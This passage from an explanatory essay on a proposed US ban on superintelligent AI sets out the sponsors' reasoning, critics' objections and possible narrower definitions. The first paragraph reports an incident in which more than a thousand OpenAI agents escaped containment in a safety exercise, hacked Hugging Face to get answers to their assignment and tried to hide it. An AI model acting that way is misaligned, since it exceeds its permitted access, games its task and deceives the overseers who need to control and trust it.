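The sponsors think the danger justifies a broad rule. Sanders asked in an interview whether people wanted an intelligence that "could act independently of human control". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes one of the incidents he cited, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide their actions. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher.

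If one missed system could permanently end human control, it is worth burdening many harmless ones to catch it. This is the drone example's reasoning with a very large *k*. It also favors acting early, since a precise definition might become possible only after someone had built the system. The sponsors also want the United States to pursue international agreements so that developers elsewhere don't take over the work, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

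Critics answer that the harmless systems are valuable. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF (2026), called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" that could deprive the public of medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower prices. He was responding to the sponsors' announcement on September 3, before they had released the text, so he was objecting to the idea of a ban. Reason objected to the ban's breadth in an article headlined "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..."

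The sponsors could meet much of the second objection while keeping the ban. They could delete the word "match", specify the people and tasks to compare AI systems against, and let the new department use published tests to decide which systems the ban covers. A separate licensing rule could cover systems that show the warning signs, with prison sentences reserved for cases where a company knowingly built a banned system. Critics who oppose any limit on AI's abilities would still object, but a company could tell whether its current products were legal.

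Even the bill's broad definition would probably not cover the drug company's toxicity model, which is useful for only one kind of task. The pause, which targets the most advanced systems, might not cover it either.

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and the news site Transformer judged that month that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would have to define how much of the development work AI must do for the ban to apply. Anthropic tried to define much the same thing with its research threshold, but wrote in its July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".
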